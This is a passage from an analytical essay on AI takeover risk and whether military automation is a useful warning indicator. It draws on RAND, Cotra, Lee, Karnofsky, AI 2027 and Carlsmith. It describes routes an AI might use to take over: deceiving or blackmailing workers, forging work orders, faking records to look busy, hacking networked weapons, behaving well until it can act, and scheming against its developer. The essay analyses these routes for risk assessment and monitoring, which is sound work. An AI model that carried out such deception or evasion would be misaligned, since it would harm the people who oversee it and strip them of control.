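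The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, made this objection a month after the study appeared, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. It cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, about 0.01 percent of the population. The group adds that once an AI had control, it could cause human extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

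The Rotterdam figure is misleading as a measure of the force required, because a German army had already invaded the country and the Dutch surrendered to that army as well as to the bombers. The attack depended on soldiers, pilots and mechanics, and the bottleneck view is about this kind of human contribution. The example still supports the narrower claim that an attacker can win control with few deaths and leave the workforce alive to keep things running.

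One reader of the essay objected that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and that bringing in loss of control unfairly judged the study by a different standard. That is a fair defense of the study, but not of using the four requirements to judge takeover risk, since an AI could fall well short of them and still take power. RAND has looked at lesser disasters elsewhere. For example, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which rogue AI agents control robots, drones, and water and power systems.

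### Robots that combine several abilities

A second RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), applies similar reasoning to individual machines. It considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, gained control of the robots now spreading through homes, roads and warehouses. Its worst cases involve robots that combine mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run such an AI. A single software update or hack might give an attacker control of a fleet of these robots. The attacker could be a hostile state or the AI itself.

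The combination of abilities matters because weakness in one limits what an attacker can do with the others. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner moves around by itself but has no hands. A robot with excellent hands but little computing power would be less useful to an attacker with advanced AI, because it could not run the AI on board. The paper therefore recommends the cybersecurity principle of least functionality: a robot should have only the hardware and software that its job requires, and its makers should have to justify anything more. It also suggests that regulators could ban fully autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, to deliberately keep a human bottleneck in the chain.

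The paper's example of a catastrophe does not need all three abilities in one machine. In it, robots, autonomous vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless cars block the highways and locomotives block the railway. Most of these machines have no hands, and the damage comes from their numbers and coordination. According to the paper, if robots had already taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people left to restore services. Automating upkeep would then remove a human bottleneck and weaken society's ability to recover.

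In a footnote, Vermeer and colleagues exclude the case that matters most for military automation, which is robots that an adversary nation builds and deploys in warfare. They would ban the production and sale of armed robots with general intelligence for all civilian uses, even if governments allowed them for military use. Applying the argument to armies requires adapting it, because the three abilities matter differently there. Dexterity, for example, affects an army's sustainment more than its firepower. A missile-carrying drone can kill without fingers, but a force needs something with fingers to change the drone's engine and load its missiles.

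### Counting the people AI still needs

A practical problem with the minimum rule is that all real forces may score zero. Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the humans from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 percent. Plows, seed drills and combine harvesters have made farms vastly more productive, but without farm workers they would stand idle and everyone would starve. If armies are like farms in this respect, even Force A's sustainment score of 0.1 would be unprecedented, and a country could automate for decades while its minimum stayed at zero.

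The farming example also shows that machines may do most of the work in a sector even though none of it would continue without people. In such a sector, an analyst who records the share of work that machines do will get a much higher figure than one who records the share that would continue without people. The invented scores use the second measure, but most of the data that governments and companies collect probably fits the first better.

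Cotra divides the path beyond zero into three stages.

| Stage | What happens when the humans leave a sector |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, perhaps catastrophically, but for the first time by less than 100 percent |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AI systems left instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people had become a burden |

Chess is already at the third stage. Computers alone win more games per dollar than teams of computers and people, since the human partner can at best agree with every move. Farming has reached neither adequacy nor parity, even though removing the machines would cut yields by well over 90 percent. The loss from removing machines and the loss from removing people don't have to add up to 100 percent, because people and machines depend on each other.

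Cotra applies the stages to AI research and AI production, two domains that she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She thinks adequacy in AI research is close and would not be totally shocked to learn that it had already been reached. People could easily miss it, because nobody would hand all their research to AI systems that could barely do it. For the same reason, an army is unlikely to dismiss its mechanics just to test whether its drones can keep flying without them.

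She connects the last stage of AI production to armies. She argues that AI systems and robots that did every job in mining, construction and chipmaking better without human help would also beat humans at any contest with a measurable physical result. By then, she argues, every country would rely on an entirely automated military, and taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. Her argument gives good reason to think that countries could fully automate their forces at that stage. Whether they all would is partly a political choice, and she says little about that choice in her post.

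Self-sufficient AI comes before production supremacy. In her January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra tests for it by asking whether the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, they would have to maintain the power supply and repair the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centers. The test depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run robots in a power plant would still fail, or at least struggle, if people had never given it the robots.

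Such a test has only two outcomes, so its result gives little information about how close the world is to passing it. In her debate with Lee, Cotra proposed measuring this by counting the people AI systems still need. She wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, record which tasks people do and which robots do, and track how the number of necessary people changes. She guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people.

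Cotra thinks it matters a lot for takeover risk whether keeping the AI systems going takes a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. If it takes only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. It would be hard to threaten or bribe tens of millions of people one by one, but an AI might manage it with a few hundred.

A count avoids some of the problems of an index because it has a natural unit and needs no weights. It can also show a fall from tens of millions to one million when a minimum score would stay at zero, and it can distinguish between forces that have the same share. For example, two armies might both score 0.1 on sustainment, one because it depends on 200,000 mechanics across a continent and the other because it depends on 300 at two depots. It would be much easier for an AI to win over 300 mechanics than 200,000.

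Cotra's guess, however, is about the number of people who keep AI systems running, not the number who keep an army running. The two groups overlap at power plants and chip factories but not at ammunition depots. The count is also hard to make. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd tasks, and no one can be sure how irreplaceable those people are. A simple headcount would give the same weight to a technician who knows a machine's quirks and a laborer whom the AI could replace within an hour.

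### The last one percent

Cotra asked Lee whether millions of robots could sustain an AI civilization with only thousands of people doing the rest of the work. Lee did not find this plausible. He expects companies to buy specialised machines, such as robots bolted to a factory floor, and pair them with a person who brings the parts, repairs breakdowns or unloads the truck. Such machines are cheaper and sturdier than humanoid robots and may do 95 to 99 percent of a job. Paying someone to do the rest makes more sense than building a robot that can do everything, so companies would expand production by adding both machines and workers.

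The remaining tasks are scattered across the world's mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces, and each needs someone on the spot. Lee did not know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions, but he was confident it would be more than thousands. If he is right, different rules for combining measures can give very different results. In his example of a mine where one percent of the work requires a person, the mean share of automated work is 0.99, but the share of output that would continue without people may be zero.

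The disagreement shows in their forecasts.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10 percent |
| Median forecast | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10 to 20 percent |

Much of the gap comes from disagreement over whether robots lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra leans towards brains. If she is right, better AI could make the thousands of existing humanoid robots far more useful almost at once, and companies would then build many more. Lee thinks bodies are a serious obstacle too. He points to the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control, and to the way human tissue repairs itself. He also doubts that progress on the last few percent of cases is predictable. By his account, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly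 ten years ago, and forecasting when it would reach 99.99 percent proved very hard.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI systems on much of that knowledge, because automating chip production is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will be able to work out unfamiliar tasks by reading and by trial and error. Her first point is stronger for chip factories than for obscure suppliers further up the chain, where the incentive to automate is weaker. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any task.

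Cotra also does not rule out a route that needs no humanoid robots. A superintelligent system might direct people and machines in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological, self-replicating devices that could then do the physical work. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Neither offered decisive evidence, and such a breakthrough could not be predicted by counting factory workers.

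Lee and Cotra mostly agree on what to watch in the next two or three years. Both named the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands, and Lee added cost and ease of repair. He would take a rapid increase in humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives some mixed early evidence. Humanoid numbers are growing faster than those of many products at a comparable stage, but they are still tiny, and doubling from a few hundred is much easier than doubling from 500,000. Most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, because few of today's models can do much useful work. That fits Lee's view of the present but doesn't contradict Cotra's forecast, which depends on what happens when the robots become useful.

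### When people fill the gap

Even if Lee is right that people will still be doing the last one percent decades from now, that would protect humanity from an AI takeover only if those people would refuse to do the work for an AI. Cotra concedes in her January post that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people with the stolen money. Even RAND's list includes the ability to persuade or deceive people, which would help an AI get them to work for it.

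The minimum rule can allow for this if c stands for the share of the human work that people would go on doing for the AI:

effective score = xᵢ + c(1 − xᵢ)

If half the work of Force A's mechanics and drivers continued, its sustainment score would rise from 0.1 to 0.55 without any new robots. Force B's scores would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If nine-tenths of the human work continued, Force A would reach 0.91. The force's minimum then depends mostly on c, the share of human work that continues. Of the five measures, only human control might bear on c, because good control might help people notice whom they were working for.

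Cotra and Lee discussed an extreme version, in which an AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its physical tasks. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything themselves, though he estimated it would take tens of millions of people. He hoped they would not put up with it. That hope is reasonable if the takeover is open and everyone knows the AI is giving the orders. Even then, workers spread across thousands of sites would struggle to organise a refusal, and the AI could threaten them separately.

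The bottleneck view is weaker if a takeover is hidden, because even a large number of necessary people may then offer little protection. If Cotra's guess is right, tens of millions of people already do the work that sustains AI systems. Most do it for wages, and a miner in Chile has no particular reason to know which data center will use the copper. Soldiers and military contractors know more about whom they serve, but a mechanic who receives a valid-looking work order and his usual pay will probably repair a drone.

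## The case that AI capability matters more than military automation

On the capability-first view, a sufficiently capable AI could obtain most of the force it needs by deceiving people. For example, it could forge a work order so that a mechanic at a depot with no automation repairs a drone for it. A government that measured only the automation of its own forces could therefore record low scores every year and be wrongly reassured.

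Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, made the argument in 2022. He set aside whether AI systems would want to attack humanity, assumed that they would work together to do so, and concluded that they could win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a more pessimistic version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humanity would lose to a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task, even though nobody can say how it would win. A chess beginner can likewise be sure of losing to a strong program without being able to predict its moves.

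### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

Karnofsky thinks that AI would not have to be superintelligent to win. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely at a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has just finished training could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second:

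10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. They would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky based both inputs on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, and both are very uncertain. But even if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would still be about three million copies.

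These workers would have no bodies and would run on servers that people could switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. He expects the AI systems to look first for a safe base, perhaps a building that human allies rent for them. They might also stay on a company's servers and fake the records to appear busy with its work. He calls these examples speculative and gives no probability for any of them.

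The assumption that the copies would cooperate matters at least as much as their number. Copies of one system might well share a goal, but rival companies' systems might not. Karnofsky guessed in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025) that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in coordination between AI systems at different companies.

### Four routes to force

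The first route is to recruit or deceive people. Karnofsky mentions manipulation, blackmail, threats, and sincere promises to treat allies better once the AI is in charge. With enough helpers, an AI wouldn't need autonomous weapons, robotic factories or automated repair shops, because soldiers, workers and mechanics would do the work. Human control would still have to be weak in practice, so that people either didn't notice they were serving the AI or went along with it.

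People disagree about how persuasive an AI would have to be to take over. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of how AI might take over, deliberately avoids assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Its AI, Agent-5, gains influence through good advice and ordinary lobbying. The forecasters think their story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible as long as the AI offers officials something they already want, which in the story is victory over China. An AI that wanted something its users opposed would need more than a lobbyist's skills.

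The second route is to take over machines that are already connected to a network. Military automation matters most on this route, because weapons without software, such as ordinary rifles, can't be hacked. The AI would need integration, and weapons that fire by themselves or by remote control. It could get past formal human control with stolen credentials, and it could manage without production or sustainment until stocks ran out. But an AI could also use its access to disable a force instead of commanding it. A fully crewed navy would score low on autonomy but could still be helpless if its communications and fuel-ordering software failed on the same day.

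The third route is for the AI to build a new force by directing factories to make robots, which then help build more factories. The robots would not exist when a government took its measurements, so the government would get no warning of them from its scores. The AI would need raw materials, existing factories, permission to use them and, at least at first, a large human workforce.

The fourth route is new technology, such as a weapon that is cheap and quick to build but can overpower an army, or an engineered pathogen. None of the five measures would register it. The AI would need laboratories and time for experiments. If the weapon killed the people who run the power stations, the AI would also need another way to keep its computers on. Karnofsky considers a pathogen one of the worst choices for an early AI, because it would enrage and alert everyone without putting the AI in control. In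 *AI 2027*, the AI releases its biological weapons only in 2030, when a robot economy can already run without people.

| Route | What it bypasses | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting or deceiving people | Autonomy, production, sustainment | Weak human control in practice |
| Taking over networked machines | Formal human control; production and sustainment while stocks last | Integration; autonomous or remotely controlled weapons |
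| Building a robot economy | Today's scores on all five measures | Factories, materials, permission, human workers at first |
| Inventing new technology | All five measures | Laboratories, time for experiments, power and chips afterwards |

### Losing control before the robots arrive

*AI 2027* combines all four routes, and the order of events matters for anyone using military automation as a warning. In the version that ends in takeover, an AI company finds signs in September 2027 that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests. By December, Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials, members of Congress and military leaders. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

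The military build-up comes afterwards. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is developing terrifying new weapons, and they overcome their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. Chinese AI systems make the same case in Beijing. By the end of that year, the new factories produce a million robots a month. A ministry that measured the automation of its forces every January would have seen little cause for concern in 2028 and a sharp rise in 2029, about a year too late.

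A story cannot show that events would happen in this order. The forecasters tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, but they compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. Some of the dates have also slipped. The story has AI research fully automated in 2027, but by July 2026 the median forecast of lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

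The story also offers a point in favor of human armies. In December 2027, Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". The humans' mistake at that stage is to trust it. If they realised what it was, they would still have soldiers to send to the data centers.

### Converting car factories

Of these routes, the robot economy has the most detailed claims about speed. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview she recorded with Kokotajlo in September 2025, Rodriguez writes that he expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy "in months". In the interview, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said that ordinary obstacles would slow the process enormously, which was why it took "a whole year" in the AI 2027 story.

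His argument assumes that superintelligence already exists, with perhaps a million copies running. Factories make millions of cars every year, and he thinks robots probably need similar parts and materials. A rich AI company could therefore buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make humanoids, mining and construction robots, autonomous vehicles and machine tools. At first, millions of people would do the physical work. An AI watching through a phone camera could tell an unskilled worker where each part goes.

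Kokotajlo bases his estimate of the speed on wartime production. During the Second World War, American car factories helped to expand aircraft production by orders of magnitude. He guesses that superintelligent managers could carry out such a conversion about five times faster than people did, so a mobilisation that once took five years would take one. He reasons that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, people are not close to any natural limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He acknowledges that there is no real data on this ability. The comparison with Musk also rests on a few companies that succeeded, and some of their speed may have come from money, luck or good suppliers.

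Kokotajlo also assumes governments would give the project wartime priority. He expects the United States and China each to fear losing a war to the other's robots, and investors to invest heavily once superintelligence has repaid them many times over. He says international regulation could slow the build-up, but he does not expect any. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise expects a first phase in which AI directs human labor. This phase could spread quickly because it requires only better thinking, but Forethought notes that in practice the pace would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

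Operating the robots may be easier than making them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the skills to run machinery, and notes that language models today operate robot arms and fly drones. Kokotajlo agrees that AI would learn to control robots quickly and thinks mass production is the bigger bottleneck. The converted factories would also have to make robots that last, since millions of machines that broke down after a few days would be of little use as an army.

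The claims about growth after the first year are even bolder. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, while the robot economy in *AI 2027* could double in about a year, even without trading with humans. At those rates, over five years the human economy would grow by 19 percent and the robot economy would become 32 times as large. The forecasters note that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a factory consists of presses, furnaces and precision tools, which are harder to make than cars, so this comparison probably overstates how fast factories could copy themselves. Kokotajlo also points to grass, which doubles in weeks, and algae, which double in hours. Both show that physics allows rapid copying, but not how soon engineers could match it.

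### The logistics objection

Some people who take AI risk seriously think these accounts underrate logistics. An AI might plan a factory in an hour, but trucks would still have to deliver the steel and someone would have to test the machines. A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let T₀ be the time people would need for a project, s the share of it that better thinking cannot shorten, and k the factor by which an AI speeds up the rest:

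T = T₀ × (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a conversion would take people five years, and two of those years go to deliveries, construction and tests that can't be sped up, then s is 0.4 and the project takes at least two years however intelligent the AI is. Kokotajlo's fivefold speed-up is possible only if s is below 0.2. Nobody has measured s for a robot economy.

Kokotajlo replies that past mobilisations faced all the usual bottlenecks and overcame them, so the historical record already includes the delays. To change his mind, a critic would have to name a specific obstacle that even a superintelligence could not get around. He has looked into several minerals that people suggested and found none scarce enough to matter. This is a good answer for permits, shortages of trained staff and badly run supply chains, since better management helps with all of these. It is weaker for steps whose length depends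 on physics or biology. Wartime planners had to wait for those steps too, but the record does not show that an AI could finish them five times faster.

The objection is stronger against plans that depend on new technology. Game-playing AI systems became superhuman by playing enormous numbers of games, each of which used few resources and had a clear result. A failed laboratory experiment, by contrast, uses up materials and weeks of work, and it may end the takeover attempt if someone notices it. Molecular machines that could build almost anything from local materials would remove most supply problems, but critics expect that an AI would need a year or more of physical trials to develop them.

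An AI that attacked too early could also lose its own power supply, because grids without staff might fail within days. Defenders of the capability-first view answer that an AI could survive on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots to scavenge more chips and panels from empty houses. Solar panels last for decades, so the AI could rebuild slowly. This plan works only if a dangerous AI can run on a few scavenged chips. Critics expect the first such systems to need far more computing power, in which case they would depend on large data centers and the people who run them.

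Neither side thinks that logistics permanently rules out a takeover. An AI that needs ten years of human labor could behave well for that long. Karnofsky said in 2025 that doing nothing might be an AI's best strategy, because people would keep giving it more responsibility until it was writing everyone's code. The main risk to the AI would be that its developer might replace it with a system that had different goals. A long wait would also give people more time to discover the AI's goals, and each secret purchase or experiment would be another chance to catch it. If the critics are right about the delays, monitoring AI systems is more likely to work.

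### What to measure first

If the capability-first view is correct, military automation is a late sign of danger on the robot-economy route, and an AI that relied on human helpers or a new weapon might never need it. Governments should therefore monitor AI systems first. Useful measures would include how long a task an AI can complete alone, how well it hacks and persuades, how much AI research it does, and whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. Warning signs on these measures should prompt action even if humans still operate all military equipment.

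Kokotajlo's current proposal follows this logic. He wants the United States and China to agree to ban the rapid acceleration that comes from AI systems automating AI research, and to make companies publish what happens in their research data centers. None of the plan's four principles concerns weapons. He also thinks it would be practical to verify such a deal, because about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare. Inspectors could probably count those data centers more easily than they could judge whether an officer's approval of a strike was more than a formality.

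Alignment is much harder to measure than computing power. An AI that was waiting for a chance to take over would do well on tests of behavior, which is why Kokotajlo worries about failures that become visible only when it is too late to correct them. In *AI 2027* the warning signs appear, but they are circumstantial, and the committee explains them away. A government that follows the capability-first view may therefore have to act on capability alone, and it would sometimes restrict a harmless AI.

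People who hold this view can still accept that the five measures matter while AI is roughly at human level. In 2022, Karnofsky wrote that if AI systems already operated many drones and other weapons, it could be fairly easy for them to defend territory against humans. An AI too weak to recruit or build an army might still be able to seize an automated one, so automating a force lowers the capability at which AI becomes dangerous.

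Karnofsky also sees great value in making takeover very hard during that period, because people could then use human-level AI for safety research before more powerful AI arrived. He estimates that even a few months of this research could yield millions of person-years of work. Keeping people in charge of weapons and repair depots is one way to gain those months. Yudkowsky and Soares have less reason to value such precautions, since they expect a superintelligence to win regardless of what humans still control.

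## The case for a probability model

How much an automated army helps an AI depends on what the AI can already do without one, and nobody knows how capable AI systems will be when one of them first attempts a takeover. Supporters of the probability view want the estimate to include that uncertainty and to count an automation measure only where it changes the chance of some step in a takeover. If an army automates the trucks that deliver its office furniture, its sustainment score rises, but the estimate should not change because no takeover becomes easier.

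### A first calculation

A simple version of the model has three factors:

risk = Σ P(c) × P(attempt | c) × P(success | attempt, c, m)

Here c is a level of AI capability, and P(c) is the chance that AI reaches that level within a fixed period, such as ten years. The vertical bar means "given", so P(attempt | c) is the chance that an AI of that capability tries to take over. The letter m stands for the set of automation measures and appears only in the last factor. The analyst multiplies the three factors for each level of capability and adds the results.

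The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Moderate capability | Very high capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this capability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of an attempt | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success, low automation | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success, high automation | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With low automation, the risk is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 3.0 percent. With high automation, it is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 5.5 percent.

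Automation makes a moderately capable AI twenty times as likely to succeed, and a very capable one only 1.6 times as likely. But the very capable AI accounts for 1.8 of the roughly 2.5 percentage points of added risk, because it is more likely to try and its chances were already much higher. Someone who holds the capability-first view could point out that the very capable AI accounts for most of the total risk with or without automation, while someone who wants to keep people in the army could answer that automation nearly doubles that total. Both points are correct for these numbers, but the numbers would change with a different split between moderate and very high capability.

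The formula includes no method for converting five automation scores into a chance of success. An analyst still has to judge whether the hypothetical Force A, with its deadly weapons and dependence on mechanics, gives an AI better odds than the evenly automated Force B. The dispute over whether to use the weighted mean or the minimum therefore remains in the last factor, but it becomes a dispute about whether a particular attempt would work, which people can address with evidence.

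The simple model also leaves out how automation affects P(attempt), although better odds of success can strengthen an AI's motive to try. If high automation also raised the chance of an attempt from 0.05 to 0.1 for the moderate AI and from 0.2 to 0.3 for the very capable one, the risk would be 8.6 percent instead of 5.5 percent. But an AI that expects armies to become much more automated next year has a reason to wait, which could lower P(attempt) for a while.

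### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known precedent for this kind of estimate is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as military strategy, hacking or persuasion.

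His argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
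| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note reporting that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He didn't give new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had revised.

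The first two premises roughly correspond to P(c), the next two to P(attempt), and the fifth to P(success). The sixth is a value judgment that an estimate of takeover risk doesn't need. The fourth premise is narrower than P(attempt) because it requires damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which leaves out smaller attempts that fail. The fifth is also narrower than P(success) because it requires nearly everyone in the world to lose power permanently, while an AI that seized one country would also count as an AI takeover.

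Military automation mainly affects the probability of the fifth of Carlsmith's six premises. He argues that, other things equal, a misaligned AI would find weapons, drones, factories and power grids much easier to control if they ran without human labor. He also lists armed drones and robots among the means an AI might use to destroy or coerce. He gives neither point its own probability, and he lists them alongside money, hacking, secrecy, persuasion and hired help. He thinks an AI could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services.

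Adjusting Carlsmith's estimate for military automation risks double counting. He expected that much more of the world's infrastructure might be automated by the time such AI systems existed, so his 40 percent presumably allows for some of this already. A new robotic munitions plant should raise the figure only if armies are automating faster than he assumed. If an analyst decided they were and raised the probability of the fifth premise from 40 to 50 percent, the product would rise from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

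Automation might even lower the figure. Carlsmith stresses that an AI's success depends on the opposition it meets as well as its own abilities, and he expects future defenders to have better tools for detecting and stopping it, some built with AI. An automated force under reliable human control could be one of those tools. He also notes that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail, which supports linking P(attempt) to the chance of success.

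### Choosing indicators by what they would change

If automation measures matter only through the probabilities they change, an analyst can rank them by how much they would change the final estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute has used this method for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this quantity "value of information" and defines it as the average amount a forecaster's estimate would move on learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is.

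If U is the event that matters and C is the indicator, the value is:

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how far the new estimate q is from the old estimate p. On a logarithmic scale, a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent can count for more than a move from 15 to 18 percent. The researchers then divide the result by the highest possible value, the value of knowing for certain whether U will happen.

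In the earlier invented example, takeover risk is 5.5 percent if armed forces become highly automated and 3.0 percent if they don't. If an official thinks high automation has an even chance, learning whether it will happen would be worth about 1.1 percent of the maximum. If the official thinks it has only a one in twenty chance, the answer would be worth about 0.3 percent, because it would probably confirm what the official already believed. So an alarming indicator can still be worth little to monitor if the official is already fairly sure what it will show.

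### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues tried the method in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The eleven "skeptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field. The two groups read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

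The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible indicators, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer were "yes".

The groups barely converged. The median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, which was unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

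The indicator that most reduced the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair from opposite groups, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates slightly if nobody found these abilities. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold if somebody did find them, but that skeptic gave this only a 1 percent chance.

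No question measured how automated any armed force was, and the closest ones were about war, weapons and robots. The table gives each group's median estimates. The baselines for comparing the risk figures are the groups' starting points, which were 25 percent for the concerned group and 0.1 percent for the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
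|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan | 30% | 22% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power, for example by seizing weapons | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
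| A robot assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.2% |

Among the questions settled by 2030, war between major powers was the second most informative for the concerned group, at about 2 percent of the maximum. The forecasters wrote little about their reasons, so it isn't clear whether they were thinking of automated weapons, a breakdown in cooperation on safety, or governments rushing out untested AI. The extinction technology question came second for the skeptics, many of whom doubted that anything could kill everyone. For each group, the most informative question was whether respected people on its own side would change their minds. Such changes may be worth watching, but a defense ministry can't measure them by inspecting an army.

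Another question asked about disasters caused by AI, and its rules excluded the use of AI drones in Ukraine because similar violence could plausibly have happened without the technology. The fourth event in the table includes hacking as another form of power-seeking. AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, but the answer would be "yes" only if a developer then tried to disable or destroy the system responsible.

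These results are weak evidence about which military measures matter. Each group had eleven people, so chance could have produced much of the ranking. The researchers also defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not meet that definition, and one concerned participant lowered an estimate partly by moving some probability from catastrophe to takeover. Military measures might matter more if forecasters were asked about takeover directly.

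The study also showed that any question of the form "how much risk would there be if this happened?" is ambiguous. Most participants seem to have considered everything they could infer from the event, as well as what it would cause. A highly automated army could raise an estimate because it makes takeover easier, or because only very advanced AI could have built it. In the probability model, the first effect belongs in P(success) and the second in P(c). If an official asks experts for a single adjustment, their answers will combine both effects.

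### Correlated steps and missing routes

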